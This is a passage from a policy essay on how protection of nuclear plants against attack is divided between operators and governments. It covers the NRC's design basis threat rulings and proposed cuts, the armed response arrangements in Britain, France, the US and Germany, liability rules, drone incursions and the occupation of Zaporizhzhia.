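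Since 2002 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had required operators to plan how they would keep the reactor and spent fuel cool if fire or explosion destroyed large parts of a plant. It said that engineering studies of a limited number of plants had confirmed that an airliner was unlikely both to damage the reactor core and to release enough radioactivity to affect public health. It considered beamhenges, steel shields against aircraft, unnecessary because existing measures were sufficient.

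The court upheld the exclusion. Hall compared an airliner to a missile, since attackers use it as an explosive weapon, not to enter the site. Guards can fight people who arrive by truck, but after a crash "there are no surviving crew members" to engage. Once the NRC had put aircraft outside the DBT for this reason, it did not have to consider beamhenges in the same rulemaking.

This is the least convincing part of the opinion. Beamhenges need no missiles or permission to fire, and in 1994 the NRC had justified truck barriers by saying they were practical to build. By the same reasoning, it should have asked whether a steel shield was practical, not whether guards could fight a pilot. Guards may have no one to fight in a suicide truck bombing either. Hall replied that the NRC had required truck barriers out of prudence, which did not oblige it to require barriers for aircraft. One of the footnotes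 contains a better distinction. There are far fewer aircraft than trucks or boats, governments regulate them much more closely, and federal agencies can monitor airspace in a way they cannot monitor every road and waterway. That is a reason to give the task to the state, which can do it better.

The petitioners also argued that the NRC could not call protection adequate when part of it depended on others. On this point the court relied on *Riverkeeper v. Collins*, a 2004 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. That court had held that the NRC did not abdicate its duty by leaving air threats to other agencies if it had concluded, "right or wrong", that those agencies were dealing with the threats. It said that relying on other agencies "is not equivalent to ignoring the risk", and noted that the aviation authorities and the military had more than once protected the airspace over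 particular plants from seemingly credible threats.

*Riverkeeper* allows the regulator to count the state's contribution but, as the words "right or wrong" show, does not establish that the contribution is large enough. Still, the NRC can no longer go as far as its predecessor did in 1967. Hall observed that the very broad freedom *Siegel* had given it to ignore enemy attacks and sabotage would not apply today, because the NRC had since made the DBT part of adequate protection and Congress had ordered it to revise the DBT. If the NRC relies on the air force, it has to explain why that is enough.

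Judge Thomas thought the NRC had not explained this. In a partial dissent, he accepted the test itself as a "proxy for the division of responsibility between public and private forces" but would have ruled for the petitioners on aircraft. The studies publicly available to the court contradicted the NRC's reassurance. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory had warned in 1982 that a crash could lead to "serious damage if not total meltdown", and the NRC itself had found in 2001 that an aircraft had a substantial chance of doing catastrophic damage to a spent fuel pool. Thomas objected that the NRC had neither rebutted nor mentioned these findings, and had not shown the judges its own studies, even with the secret parts removed. He also could not see why the NRC was concerned about truck bombs but not airliners.

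Several of the studies Thomas cited were decades old, and none could fully account for the measures that operators adopted after 2002. The majority noted that the worst outcomes required several failures at once, many of them specific to a particular plant. So the NRC may have been right about the danger. Thomas objected that nobody outside the agency could tell, and the majority responded mainly by deferring to the agency's judgment.

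### From a design rule to an expiry date

While the Ninth Circuit was considering the case, the NRC announced a separate aircraft rule for new reactors. Since 2009, applicants have had to assess how well a design could withstand the impact of a large airliner or limit the damage, with less reliance on plant staff. The NRC still considered the federal government responsible for preventing the crash. So an operator or designer can still have a duty to limit the consequences of an attack beyond the DBT.

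That duty may now shrink. President Trump's Executive Order 14270 of April 2025 told several agencies to put expiry dates on regulations. The NRC tried to add one to the aircraft rule in December 2025, withdrew the change in January after critical comments, and adopted it in April in *The Sunset Rule* (2026). According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to Again Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026), the requirements will remain until at least 8 April 2027. The NRC will ask the public about their costs and benefits before it extends or removes them.

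The NRC argues that better aviation security has made such an attack less likely and that other rules provide much of the same protection. Operators must still plan for fires and explosions that destroy large areas of a plant. Commenters objected that these plans deal with the damage afterwards, whereas the 2009 rule influences how engineers design the reactor. The NRC conceded that the rules have slightly different objectives. But it had never considered the aircraft rule necessary for adequate protection, so it could weigh the rule's benefits against its costs. In 2009 it had calculated the costs but not the benefits, and had described the main benefit as an "improvement in knowledge". A rule justified that way is easy to remove when the government wants to cut costs.

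The June 2026 proposal keeps the DBT but changes what operators must have to meet it. The NRC would drop its requirement for at least ten armed responders at a power reactor and let each operator determine how many it needs. An operator could also rely partly on police or other armed responders from outside the site, or entirely on them if the Commission approved in advance. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers areas such as drug testing, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Nearly all of the savings would go to the industry.

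Ho Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defended the changes in an agency announcement as "eliminating unnecessary burden without compromising security". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the objective was "simply to save reactor owners money". A site that can defeat the design basis threat with eight guards does not need ten, so the NRC could in principle drop the minimum number of guards without reducing protection. That depends on good evidence that eight are enough, and the same proposal would reduce the evidence. Operators would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. The NRC has also decided to stop leading its own exercises.

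The NRC extended the comment period in July (*Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). The security rule was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the executive order behind the proposal. If the NRC adopts the option to let sites rely entirely on police, some sites without private guards could still have a DBT based on what private guards can stop.

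## Who responds to attacks beyond the operator's duty, and who pays?

Whether police can replace guards at a nuclear site depends mainly on how quickly they can arrive. Defenders can interrupt an attack only if the barriers remaining after detection delay the attackers for longer than the defenders take to respond. If a government takes responsibility for attackers above the design basis threat (DBT), the operator's sensors, walls and doors therefore largely determine how quickly the government must respond.

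### Fifteen minutes of delay

In a hypothetical case, a sensor detects intruders who still need 15 minutes to breach the barriers between them and their target. The site's guards need 5 minutes to get into position, which leaves them 10 minutes to spare. The nearest armed police need 40 minutes to reach the site, so they arrive 25 minutes after the intruders have reached the target.

This should be enough against intruders within the DBT, because the operator must have guards who can defeat them. Against stronger intruders, the guards may arrive in time and still lose while the force responsible for such intruders is travelling to the site.

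Police who arrive too late to stop attackers from reaching their target are still useful. They may trap thieves on the site, or hunt for them and recover the plutonium. After sabotage, they can retake the buildings so that engineers and fire crews can get to work. This could matter a great deal at a reactor, where wrecking the pumps does not release radiation at once. According to *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, a reactor's containment cannot completely block a release if cooling is lost for several hours or longer. Police who arrive within that time might limit the harm.

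To prevent it, the state can station a force less than 15 minutes from the target, or the operator can add more than 25 minutes of delay. Moving the sensor outward helps only if intruders then meet obstacles that take time to cross, and a hundred metres of lawn adds a few seconds. Guards can also add delay by fighting attackers they cannot defeat. If they hold an inner corridor for half an hour, the police will arrive in time. A warning from the intelligence services could help more than any wall, since the police could then be waiting at the gate, but an operator cannot count on getting one.

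### Britain and France put state forces at the site

The armed guards at British civil nuclear sites are police officers from the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, which also escorts nuclear material in transit, including a shipment from France to Japan in 2025/26. According to the Civil Nuclear Police Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), the constabulary had over 1,800 officers and staff in March 2026, some of them at four non-nuclear energy sites. Officers must deny attackers access to nuclear material and sensitive facilities, and regain control if attackers get through.

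Under regulations from 2003, the constabulary agrees with the operator how much policing a site gets, and the nuclear regulator ratifies the agreement, as the Civil Nuclear Constabulary's *Police staffing and expenditure* (2025) explains. Its officers also make up more than 60% of the extra armed police that Britain can call on in an emergency, so a wave of terrorist attacks could increase demand for them in city centres and at nuclear plants on the same day.

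France posts gendarmes, police officers with military status, inside the nuclear plants of the electricity company EDF. According to a budget report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, there were 882 of them in 2013, in 20 platoons of roughly 40 to 50 at 19 power plants and a closed reactor site. The gendarmerie began deploying these platoons in 2009 to replace units dating from 1980. A platoon's task is to neutralise terrorists or at least pin them down as early as possible. Regional teams can reinforce it, followed by the GIGN, the gendarmerie's elite unit, which can use military helicopters kept on permanent alert.

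Pinning the attackers down corresponds to the holding action in the invented case. The platoon only has to keep them away from the vital equipment until the GIGN lands, not defeat them on its own. In its 2016 reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 91228*, the interior ministry called the platoons the first level of the state's response and assigned threats from the air to the air force.

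State officers in both countries therefore do work that the IAEA's model leaves mainly to the operator. The French platoons prepare for the attackers described in a classified national directive, which contains France's equivalent of a DBT, and they respond without waiting for someone to establish that an attack exceeds it. France has more than one system, though. The budget report noted that the research agency CEA and the fuel company Areva had chosen local security teams backed by RAID, a tactical unit of the national police.

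### The United States and Germany depend more on outside help

The Congressional Research Service reported in 2014 that American nuclear power plants had more than 5,000 private guards at 65 sites, an average of about 75 per site across several shifts. Industry representatives said that plants also had emergency plans involving local, state and federal forces for attacks that might overwhelm the guards.

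Local police would normally arrive first. The FBI leads federal law enforcement against terrorism, but its specialist teams have to travel. Federal law generally stops soldiers from acting as police inside the country. One exception allows the Attorney General to request military help in enforcing the criminal law on nuclear material if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense agree that an emergency exists. Fifteen minutes would leave little time to reach that agreement, and even less to move troops.

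During the 2007 rulemaking on the DBT, two public commenters told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that outside help could not arrive in time in some regions, notably large metropolitan areas. The NRC disagreed, citing a programme of reviews led by the Department of Homeland Security. These reviews had examined plants together with the local police and emergency services and found low-cost ways to improve both. They may well have made the police better prepared, but the NRC did not give response times or compare them with how long any plant could delay attackers.

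The Department of Energy owns the sites that make and store American nuclear weapons. The NRC does not regulate their security, so the department sets the DBT for them. Contractors employ most of the guards at the department's expense. Because the department both sets the DBT and pays to meet it, it avoids a dispute with a private company over who should pay, but it also has a reason to keep the DBT affordable.

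Since 2021, Germany's Atomic Energy Act has required an "integrated security and protection concept", in which the licence holder's security measures and the state's protective measures must fit together. The authorities decide which attacks the licence holder must plan for, and it generally needs no measures against stronger ones. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, so the rules now apply mostly to spent fuel stores and other remaining installations.

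The German federal government explains the reasons for this law in its bill, *Entwurf eines Siebzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes*. According to the bill, countering terrorism is primarily the state's task, and in some cases only the state may lawfully use the necessary force. The operator has to protect the installation until the police arrive. The government prefers structural and technical measures to those that depend on staff, which makes sense if the operator's main job is to delay attackers.

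But the bill also cites court decisions under which one must assume that the state's work against crime and terrorism is effective. This limits what the authorities may demand of the operator. If a store can delay attackers for 15 minutes and the police take 40 minutes to reach it, the police will arrive 25 minutes too late despite this assumption. The requirement to coordinate the operator's measures with the state's is the most important part of the law because it gives the authorities a reason to compare the delay with the police response time.

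| Sites | First armed response | Reinforcements | Who pays for the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civil power plants | Private guards | Local and state police, FBI, in some cases the military | Operator |
| US Department of Energy | Mostly contractors' guards | Police, FBI, in some cases the military | Federal government |
| Britain | Civil Nuclear Constabulary | Local police forces | Mainly the operators |
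| France, EDF plants | Gendarmerie platoon on site | Regional gendarmerie teams, GIGN | EDF, by reimbursement |
| Germany | Operator's security service, until police arrive | Police | Operator |

### Command, handover and communications

Forces that arrive in time can still fail if they do not know whose orders to follow. When the police in the invented case reach the site, they find armed guards and attackers in several buildings, and the attackers may be wearing stolen uniforms. The police need a way to tell guards from attackers, a guide who knows which rooms are radioactive, and radios that work behind thick concrete. Someone must also decide whether the reactor's operators should stay in the control room or leave. The guards and police have to settle all this beforehand in a contingency plan and practise it together.

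France specifies who commands at each stage. Normally, a platoon belongs to the gendarmerie's commander for the *département*, the local administrative area, but takes its day-to-day direction from the plant's director. In a crisis, the prefect, who represents the government in the *département*, has overall authority, and the gendarmerie commander directs all the gendarmes in and around the site. The platoon's leader commands any units that enter the site until the GIGN arrives and takes command of every force inside.

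Command inside the fence thus passes to the GIGN during the fight, which is risky. The gendarmerie reduces the risk by having the GIGN train the platoons from the start, retrain them every two years and approve their specialised equipment. The platoons also work under the GIGN's tactical control before the unit reaches the site. When GIGN officers take over, the platoons already follow the same procedures as they do.

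A plan must also specify what the first defenders should do. Environmental activists have broken into French plants several times, and critics took the slow arrests as proof of poor security. According to the budget report to the Assemblée nationale, arrests are slow because a platoon first gathers around the plant's vital points, as it would in a terrorist attack. It goes after the intruders only once it has ruled out terrorism and any danger to those points, which can take several minutes. This is a fair answer if the platoon reaches the vital points before the intruders could, but the time it takes to arrest a protester at the fence doesn't show whether it does.

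Britain's nuclear police consider their communications a weakness. In the Civil Nuclear Police Authority's 2025/26 register of its main risks, the highest score, 18 out of 25, went to the risk that its command, control and communications centre is inadequate to support the mission. The authority expected the score to fall after it moved its headquarters in September 2026 and installed a new system. It gave the risk that the constabulary could not carry out its core mission a score of only 10, so it evidently thought that officers could work around the problem. Still, a force already on site needs its control centre most when it has to bring in other forces.

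### What the exercises found

The most detailed public results come from the United States. In 2012 the NRC carried out 23 inspections with mock attacks, 22 at power plants and one at a fuel facility. According to the Congressional Research Service, inspectors found deficiencies during 11 of them. They recorded 19 findings of low significance, one of greater significance, and three violations in the least serious category. In one exercise the mock attackers destroyed or damaged a complete "target set", a group of components vital to the plant's safety.

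The 2012 results suggest that guards usually defeat attackers within the DBT but that a well-run mock attack sometimes succeeds. One year is a small sample, and sites have to correct their weaknesses promptly, so the results may be a poor guide to the same plants today. They also don't show how police or soldiers would do against a stronger force, because the mock attackers stay within the DBT.

Critics have also questioned who plays the attackers. In 2007 the security company Wackenhut both managed the industry's mock attack team and guarded many of the plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledged that people might see a conflict of interest. It answered that team members could not take part in exercises at their own sites and, more importantly, that the NRC designed, ran and evaluated the exercises. Once the NRC stops leading the exercises, the operators will have more say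 over how hard they are.

Britain's regulator evaluates exercises in which the constabulary takes part, and in 2025/26 it graded all of them "adequate". Having an outside body test a state force at all is a good sign, but the public cannot tell from that grade how strong the mock attackers were or how close they came to succeeding.

In France, the ministry responsible for energy organises a protection exercise every 12 to 18 months, and the GIGN also runs major exercises that test the gendarmerie's whole chain of response. A state that intends to rely on reinforcements needs tests of this kind, because they include the journey and the handover as well as the fight at the site. According to the budget report, an IAEA review team endorsed the French model after visiting the Gravelines plant in 2011. These invited experts visited only one plant, so their endorsement cannot show how fast the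 GIGN would reach the other 19 sites.

### Should American guards be federal officers?

Some commenters on the 2007 rule wanted the federal government to take over security at nuclear plants, or at least to integrate the local, state and federal response. They argued that a plant's guards could not handle an air attack. Replacing the guards would not by itself stop an aircraft, but the case for federal guards extends beyond air attacks. Federal officers could have weapons that private guards cannot legally have, so the NRC could reasonably expect more of them and raise the DBT. The government would also have its own force in place to respond within the 15-minute deadline.

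The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studied the idea of using federal guards in 1976 and concluded that they would be no more effective than properly trained private ones. It repeated this view in 2007 and added several objections. The operator's staff would run the reactor while federal staff protected it, and this split could cause conflict and confusion in an emergency and make the plant less safe. The NRC would also change from an independent regulator into a provider of security. It would need more than 7,000 new federal workers, over twice its staff at the time, and the government might have to spend more than $1 billion a year.

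Divided command is a reasonable worry, because a guard commander may want to lock a building while the shift supervisor needs to send an engineer into it. But Britain and France have had these two classes of employees for years, and France has written down who commands whom. The United States will also have a divided command in any attack serious enough to bring in the police, and practising for it would at least be easier with a force that is there every day.

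The objection about independence applies mainly to a force run by the NRC, which past bills in Congress proposed. In Britain, a separate police authority runs the force and the nuclear regulator evaluates it, and Congress could set up the same arrangement. The NRC's $1 billion cost estimate is also a weaker objection than it seems, because it covers only the additional cost to the federal government. Operators would no longer have to pay their private guards, so the additional cost to the country as a whole would be different. Congress could also make operators reimburse the government.

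The NRC also argued, more persuasively, that a country should allocate its security forces by comparing the risks to all its sensitive infrastructure. Federal agencies considered nuclear plants the best protected part of that infrastructure already, and 7,000 more officers might do more good elsewhere. The NRC preferred to reinforce plants with the National Guard or police when necessary, as governments had already done at a number of sites. That works well if there is a warning, but in a surprise attack, reinforcements face the same delay as anyone else who has to drive to the plant.

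The experience of Britain and France shows that state forces at plants are workable, but not that they are better than well-trained private guards. Nobody has published a comparison of how private guards, police and gendarmes perform against the same attackers.

### Paying for the forces

Operators, rather than taxpayers, can bear most of the cost of state forces stationed at nuclear plants. The British constabulary spent £178.7 million in 2025/26, up from £154.1 million the year before, partly because of pay rises and the four additional sites. The operators it protects provide most of the money and repay government loans for large investments over time. In France, EDF reimbursed the gendarmerie for the full cost of the platoons, which was €74.7 million in 2013, including €57.1 million for pay. EDF also covered the grants that local authorities received to build the gendarmes' barracks.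 The French state owned most of EDF at the time, so some of the money came indirectly from the public.

The reimbursement covers the platoons. Taxpayers presumably pay for most of the backup forces, such as the GIGN and the air force, as they do for local police and the FBI in the United States. Broadly, operators pay for the forces at the site, and governments pay for those that also protect the rest of the public.

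The German bill justifies sharing the cost by looking at who causes the risk. According to the bill, the danger of an attack comes from the political situation and from criminals, so the operator is not its main cause. But by running a nuclear installation, the operator gives attackers something they can misuse, and it is responsible for this increase in risk. The argument supports making the operator pay something but does not determine how much, which is presumably why countries' arrangements differ so much.

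When operators pay for state forces, their finances can affect the state's share of protection as well as their own. The Civil Nuclear Police Authority scored the risk of missing its budget at 17, citing pressure on its main customers. It also spent less on pay than planned in 2025/26 because it had vacancies and fewer new officers in training than forecast. It still reported meeting its target of having 90% of its deployable strength available all year. The regulator's power to ratify the level of policing is meant to stop an operator from cutting spending too far.

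### Paying for the damage

Liability law decides who compensates the victims of a successful attack, and it divides attacks differently from the design basis threat. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owners of commercial reactors must assume all liability for nuclear damage that courts award to the public. After a severe release, they must also waive most of their legal defences (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The affected reactor's insurance pays claims first, followed by contributions from all reactor owners. The American Nuclear Society's *The Price-Anderson Act* puts the total at nearly $16.1 billion for sites under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with a separate $16.6 billion for the Department of Energy's activities. In 2024 Congress extended the Act until the end of 2065, according to the NRC.

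The Price-Anderson Act does not cover "claims arising out of an act of war", as quoted in the *Report on the Price-Anderson Act*. It has no such exclusion for terrorism, so the most natural reading is that it covers terrorist attacks. But testimony to the United States Senate in January 2002 warned that the war exclusion raised "obvious questions" about such attacks and suggested that Congress might clarify the text. A court might have to decide whether a bombing by foreign agents, with no declared war, was terrorism or an act of war.

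Two international conventions use a similar division. The Paris Convention of 1960 has mainly western European members, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to countries worldwide. Both free the operator from liability for damage directly caused by armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. Neither exempts terrorism as such, so an operator is normally liable for damage terrorists cause, even if the operator was not negligent. When an armed group is fighting the government, it may be hard to tell whether an attack is terrorism or part of an insurrection.

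Germany has chosen not to apply the Paris Convention's exemption for war, so victims can still claim from the operator after an act of war. The 2021 text of the Atomic Energy Act, published by the Bundesamt für Justiz (the federal justice office), limits the operator's liability for war damage to €2.5 billion. Its liability for other nuclear damage in Germany, including damage from terrorism, is unlimited. If the operator's insurance or other financial cover does not pay, the federal government must pay up to €2.5 billion, less whatever that cover provides. The government can reclaim money from an operator that caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence.

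Liability does not follow the duty to prevent an attack, because a DBT depends on what attackers can do, while the exemptions in liability law depend on whether the attack is part of a war or insurrection. If 25 well-armed mercenaries overwhelm a plant's guards and damage the reactor, they are beyond the DBT, so stopping them was primarily the state's job, but the operator still owes compensation unless an exemption applies. If three soldiers of an enemy state do the damage with rifles and a small bomb, the operator had a duty to be able to stop them, but it may owe nothing because the attack was part of a war.

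This makes sense because liability law is mainly there to get money to victims quickly, and it is easier to claim from one insured company than to prove which police force or ministry should have done more. But it means that a government can fail to stop attackers it was responsible for stopping and leave the operator and its insurers with the bill. Germany's guarantee gives the treasury some financial interest in preventing such an attack, but only where the operator's own cover does not pay.

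## Does the division hold against drones and foreign armies?

Dividing protection between an operator and a state can fail in three ways. The state may be responsible for stopping the attackers but have no force near enough, as in the invented case, where the police are 40 minutes away. The operator may see an attack but have no legal power to stop it, as is usually true of American guards when a drone flies over their plant. Or the attackers may defeat the state's forces, as the Russian army did at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in 2022.

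### Drones over nuclear plants

On the evening of 6 January 2025, security staff at River Bend, a nuclear plant in Louisiana, saw about five unlit black drones roughly 100 feet above the reactor building. They lost sight of the drones four minutes later. The operator raised its alert level and notified the sheriff, the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It could do little more because, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2025), plant guards "do not have the authority to interdict or shoot down aircraft", including drones.

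The River Bend report comes from a log that the NRC released in October 2026 after a freedom of information request (Moltzen, *NRC Records*, 2026). The log contains 67 reports from 28 sites in 17 states between February 2024 and March 2026. Every entry is marked "Closed Unresolved", and none identifies who flew the drone. Almost half the reports date from eight weeks in the winter of 2024–25, when people in New Jersey were also reporting unexplained drones. The White House later said there was no evidence of a national security threat in New Jersey, so nervous observers may have mistaken some ordinary aircraft for drones. But some of the reports have better support. During a series of sightings at the Surry plant in Virginia, the control tower at a nearby military base confirmed a drone on radar at about 300 feet.

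In the most recent incident in the log, staff at the Byron plant in Illinois saw a drone over the protected area shortly after 11 p.m. on 24 March 2026. An hour later, guards and local police identified two drones over the site, and the activity continued until 1.30 a.m. The police had plenty of time to respond, but the federal rule that lets trained local officers act against drones did not take effect until July.

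Federal law limits the guards more than lack of equipment does. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists legal obstacles that long applied even to the police. Destroying or seizing a drone may break the laws that protect aircraft. Jamming its radio link may break communications law, taking control of it may break computer crime law, and even intercepting its signals to track it may count as wiretapping.

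This puts the boundary of the operator's duty in an odd place. Suppose a man climbs the fence carrying two kilograms of explosives. He is well within the DBT, and the operator must have guards who can stop him. If he stays outside and sends the same explosives over the fence by drone, the guards are allowed only to watch and report it by phone. The attacker is no stronger than before, and his drone may have cost a few hundred dollars. Unlike an airliner, a small drone may be stopped with just a jammer, but private guards would break federal law by using one, and they cannot reasonably be expected to do that.

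The government's own sites do not have this problem. The NNSA, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has systems that detect drones in its airspace, assess where they came from and what they are doing, and counter them.

The NRC and the Union of Concerned Scientists disagree about how much damage a drone could do at a power plant. In 2019, after two years of study, the NRC concluded that plants had no "risk-significant vulnerabilities" that drones could exploit for sabotage or theft, the Arms Control Association reported. The Union's *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones* responded that terrorists could use drones to defeat defences designed only for ground attacks. Both could be right, because a small drone is unlikely to break open a containment building but could film the guards' positions or bring a weapon to an insider,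 much as smugglers use drones to supply prisoners. The NRC's conclusion also predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, where small armed drones have become routine weapons.

In May 2026 a drone struck the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, according to *Drone Strikes Nuclear Power Plant in UAE* (Shahan, 2026). The authorities called it an "unprovoked terrorist attack" but did not say who was responsible, and Shahan knew of no radiation leak. The outcome fits the NRC's view that plants are hard to damage seriously, though we can't tell from one strike what a better-aimed one would do.

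### Who may bring down a drone?

Congress has started to let more people stop drones. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025, lets trained state and local police disable or destroy drones that pose a credible threat, including at critical infrastructure. Under a federal rule of July 2026, officers must complete a two-week residential course at an FBI centre in Alabama before they may bring down a drone, and contractors cannot qualify. By 1 July the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, with priority for cities hosting World Cup matches.

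The police also need permission to use jammers, which can disrupt other radio signals. On 2 July, the Federal Communications Commission granted it for 180 days, so it will lapse around the end of December unless renewed. The wireless industry's trade association, CTIA, has asked the commission to require police to notify or coordinate with affected networks before jamming a drone, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

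Even if the permission continues, police may be too far away to use the legal power the new law gives them. A trained officer in the nearest town could have helped at Byron, where the flights lasted more than two hours, but probably not at River Bend, where the drones were gone in four minutes. The July rule lets police get standing approval for operations at one site for up to a year, so an agency could station trained officers at a plant. But there are so few of them that the agency would have to leave somewhere else uncovered.

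A bill in Congress would go further and let private operators stop drones themselves. The House version is the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), and CBS News described Senator Tom Cotton's counterpart in *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped*. Cotton's bill names nuclear plants among the sites it must cover. It would let federally trained guards disrupt, seize or destroy a threatening drone, with protection from lawsuits unless they were grossly negligent or acted wilfully. Civil liberties groups and some in the aviation industry object to the risks of poorly regulated measures. The bill would not require operators to stop drones, but once guards had the legal power and the equipment, the NRC would find it harder to argue that they could not reasonably be expected to stop a small one.

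European governments have begun to make the same change. In August 2026 the French parliament allowed approved operators and their contractors to detect, jam and shoot down drones near designated sites, as Rugamer, Marchandon and colleagues reported in *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026). France plans to offer companies such as EDF a catalogue of approved systems. Poland has authorised security units working for operators to destroy drones in restricted zones around critical energy sites. Austria announced similar plans in September, and its defence minister said the state could not protect every site on its own. In Germany, countering drones is still the police's job, but the interior ministry is reviewing whether operators could help.

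These powers blur the line between operator and state. While parliament was considering the change, Socialist deputies proposed an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, under which operators could act only in coordination with the state's representative in the *département*, to keep the state responsible for countering drones. Coordination could prevent an operator from shooting down a police drone, but it could also use up the few minutes available unless the two sides agreed the rules in advance.

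Companies may hesitate to use the new powers. Sources at two energy transmission companies on NATO's eastern flank told Rugamer and colleagues that they needed more certainty about who would pay if a falling drone injured someone or damaged property. The American bill addresses this by protecting operators from liability, but that could leave an injured bystander with nobody to sue.

Operators can take some measures that don't require legal authority to bring down a drone. NRC slides suggest nets, wire cages and heavy plastic curtains around important equipment. In May 2026, more than nine years after Congress's original deadline, the FAA proposed letting operators apply for restrictions on drone flights over their sites (Holland & Knight, 2026). Restrictions should discourage careless hobbyists and make any remaining drone more suspicious, but a hostile pilot can ignore them. *Mysterious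 drones spotted flying over nuclear power plant* (Hooper, 2026) reports that at least seven drones appeared one night in July 2026 near Switzerland's Gösgen plant, which has a no-fly zone, and that a local resident raised the alarm.

Legal powers have so far changed faster than the publicly known requirements for what operators must be able to defeat. Lyman (2026), who directs nuclear power safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the NRC has never required defences against attacks by jets or drones.

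### The capture of Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Europe's largest, in the first weeks of their invasion of Ukraine. During the fighting on the night of 3 March 2022, a training building near the six reactors caught fire. Ukraine's National Guard, rather than private guards, protects the country's nuclear plants. The state therefore had both the duty to defend the plant and a force on site, but that force was far too weak to stop an invading army.

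The Ukrainian staff stayed at work because a nuclear plant needs skilled people even when it produces no electricity. Two days after the capture, the IAEA reported that managers needed the Russian commander's approval for any action, including technical measures, and that Russian forces had cut off some mobile and internet connections. That autumn, Russia declared the plant its own property and set up a company to run it. Russian forces also detained the plant's Ukrainian director for several days that autumn. In February 2024, the plant's new management barred workers who had not signed contracts with the Russian company. The IAEA put the workforce at about 4,500 then, down from 11,500 before the war.

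The whole division of duty broke down when the plant was captured. The government that attacked the plant now controls its managers and guards, and Ukraine's regulator cannot inspect it. Under the IAEA's 2021 guide, Ukraine is still primarily responsible for threats above the DBT, but it can hardly meet that responsibility at a site it does not control.

### What remains when the state has lost

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, responded in March 2022 with seven "indispensable pillars" of nuclear safety and security in wartime. The reactors, fuel pools and waste stores must remain intact, and all safety and security systems must work. Staff must be able to do their jobs and make decisions free of undue pressure. The site needs secure power from the grid, uninterrupted supplies and transport, radiation monitoring with emergency plans, and reliable communications with the regulator.

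Unlike a DBT, which starts from a description of the attacker, the pillars start from what the plant needs. They are therefore useful even after a plant has been captured, when it is too late to keep the attacker out but people can still try to keep the cooling pumps running.

In May 2023 Grossi presented five more specific principles for Zaporizhzhia to the UN Security Council. Nobody should attack the plant or attack from it. Nobody should keep heavy weapons there, or soldiers who could attack from it. The armies should not endanger its outside power supply. Equipment essential to safety should be protected from attack and sabotage, and nobody should undermine these four principles. The IAEA has no troops to enforce the principles, but since September 2022 it has kept experts at the plant who can report what the occupiers let them see.

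The power supply shows how far conditions fall short of the principles. The reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling by electric pumps. On 25 November 2026 the plant lost its last working external power line, reportedly because of military activity. It was the 28th complete loss of outside power since the invasion, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). Russia and Ukraine routinely accuse each other of endangering the plant, as Reuters noted in *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). Guards and fences at the site could not have protected a line that runs for miles across a battlefield, whoever was responsible for the damage.

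Emergency diesel generators kept the pumps running. The plant reported having enough fuel for more than ten days, and on 1 December it told the IAEA that it had received another 100 tonnes, reportedly its first delivery since March. The IAEA negotiated a ninth local ceasefire, which took effect on 5 December and allowed engineers to repair the line. By then the plant had relied on its generators for eleven days, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026).

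Engineering and diplomacy therefore protected the reactors when armed force could not. Designers had included the generators to cover ordinary grid failures, and the generators ran long enough for negotiators to reach a deal, just as a thick door delays intruders until the police arrive. Keeping the reactors shut down also helps, because nuclear fuel gives off less heat as it ages, so staff have longer to restore cooling. But each repair has required the consent of two armies, and the generators may run out of fuel before negotiators reach the next deal.

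International law offers some protection too. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, prohibits attacking a nuclear power station if that could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. It makes an exception for a station whose electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations, if an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The rule covers attacks and does not clearly forbid an army from occupying a plant it has captured intact. The amended physical protection convention does not add such a ban, because it leaves the activities of armed forces in an armed conflict to the laws of war. No court or police force can remove an army from a reactor site while the war continues.

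### What critics still ask of operators

The usual reply to Zaporizhzhia, and a good one, is that nobody can design a civilian site to withstand an army. An army that could not break into a fortified plant could surround it and cut off its power, fuel and staff. Fortifying a plant could also put it in more danger, since Additional Protocol I permits only defensive weapons there and requires the warring parties to try to keep military targets away. Critics accept that there are limits to what a site can be protected against. Lyman, who has campaigned for stronger security for decades, describes hijacked airliners as a threat "for which there are no practical protective measures."

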